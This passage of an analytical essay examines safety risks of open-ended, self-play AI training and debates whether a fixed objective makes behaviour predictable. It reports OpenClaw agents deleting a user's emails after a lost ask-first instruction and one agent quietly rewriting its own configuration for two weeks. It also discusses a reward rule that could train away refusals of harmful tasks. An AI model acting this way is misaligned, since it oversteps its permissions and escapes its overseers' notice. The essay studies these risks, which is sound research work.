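Suppose the counter does damage whenever it is more than 10 squares from its starting point, and people will accept a 5% risk of this on any given day. As seen from day 0, the risk on day 10 is zero, because the counter can't get that far in ten moves, but the risk on day 100 is about 27%.

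However, both estimates in the formula are made at the same moment. The observer knows on day 0 that the certificate won't cover day 100, and can plan to stop the game or test again before then. A wrong estimate would be worse, for example if the counter sometimes moved five squares at once and nobody knew it. The formula omits this case, which Sheth and colleagues clearly have in mind when they argue that nobody can foresee which discoveries an open-ended system will make.

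Novelty alone doesn't make harm unpredictable either. If the counter did damage only by moving two squares at once, its position would be just as hard to predict, but the risk of damage would be zero every day. AlphaGo surprised professional players with moves that could do no harm outside the game.

Sheth and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a fixed objective that would stabilize the system. When the reward is fixed, people can at least expect high-reward behaviour to be more common than low-reward behaviour. Without a fixed reward, the system's behaviour is harder to predict, and a pressure for novelty drives it away from anything people have already tested.

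Some of the paper's evidence comes from OpenClaw, an agent system. One agent reportedly began deleting a user's emails after the software condensed its working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both incidents show that a constraint can weaken or disappear while a system is running. But they are poor evidence that the trouble comes from a missing objective, because as far as these accounts show, neither agent was searching for novelty, and the first was still pursuing its assigned task.

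Sheth and colleagues' recommendations include continuous safety testing, a limit on how much each artifact may differ from the one before, and overseers that evolve with the system. An evolving overseer would make progress harder to measure, for the same reason that J-Zero's changing judge does.

### A fixed rule that favours changing tasks

The weakest point in this argument is the claim that open-ended systems have no fixed objective, which doesn't follow from the definition Sheth and colleagues use. AlphaGo always played to win and POET's walkers always earned reward for moving forward, yet Hughes and colleagues count both systems as open-ended. The language-model systems built so far also tend to keep a fixed rule for the proposer, such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner's learnability reward, which stays the same throughout training. A designer can read this rule in the code and make predictions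 from it. For example, someone who thought hard about a reward for difficulty could have predicted that a proposer would pad its theorems.

The tasks still change under this rule, though. Once the solver has mastered one task, the proposer has to find another, so the behaviour that the rule favours keeps changing. In J-Zero, the solver's reward also changes because the judge changes, and SPADE's proposer writes new reward code for each environment. The claim about a missing objective therefore only partly fits these systems.

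A fixed objective is also less of a safeguard than Sheth and colleagues suggest. The reward in CoinRun never changed, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. The models that refused fewer harmful requests after Absolute Zero training had also trained under one reward rule throughout. A certification based on their refusals before training would have been out of date within a few hundred steps. Sheth and colleagues are right that certifications can go out of date, but this can happen even with a fixed objective, and possibly even without self-written tasks.

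In a forum discussion of the work by Zhao and colleagues, one commenter described how the fixed rule itself could cause harm. The proposer might find tasks that are hard only because the solver considers them unethical. Suppose the solver refuses such a task six times out of eight and completes it twice. The learnability reward counts refusals as failures, so the proposer earns 0.75. The solver earns its reward only by completing the task, so training gradually removes its reluctance. The commenter feared that the solver would then misbehave in other ways too, because models fine-tuned to write insecure code have become more likely to misbehave in unrelated ways.

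The discussion contains no test of this idea. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's puzzles leave little room for unethical tasks, but a proposer that could write any request would leave more. A proposer with its own aims might also pick tasks that would not change those aims. None of the self-play experiments discussed so far tested for this.

### The era of experience

A similar disagreement has arisen about reinforcement learning in general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience instead of human data. Silver was a lead author of the AlphaGo work. Sutton had earlier argued that simple methods that can use huge amounts of computing power tend to outperform others in the long run, and Clune cited this argument to support his own proposal. According to TechRepublic's *Is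 ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date the new era from 2024, when AlphaProof reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning through constant interaction with a formal proof system.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI may well consist of reinforcement learning agents. But he strongly rejects the view, which he attributes to Silver and Sutton, that researchers already know roughly how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

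In the comments under his post, Byrnes clarified that his objection is to future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much more central role, which Silver and Sutton also have in mind, and not to reasoning models like OpenAI's o3. If reasoning models can learn from feedback that a correct answer is good, he expects they can also learn from feedback that flagrant lying and cheating are bad.

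Byrnes explains why he expects trouble there in a related post, *Foom & Doom 2*. People write reward functions for reinforcement learning in code, not in ordinary language, and agents can misgeneralize the goals they learn. Open-ended learning would bring further problems, and he doubts that using AIs to help supervise other AIs would do much to solve them.

Evidence from current self-play can't settle an argument about future systems, but it is relevant to the point about code. SCOPE's written rubrics show that designers can already reward qualities that would be very hard to program. But SCOPE still needed a formula, a length penalty, to keep the solver from exploiting the judge.

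Another commenter in the forum discussion thought the risk in the Absolute Zero Reasoner comes from learning from a reward signal instead of human data, and that the learner's control over its own training, which worried other people, matters much less. If that's right, going back to human-written tasks would do little to protect a model's refusals as long as the reward stayed the same.
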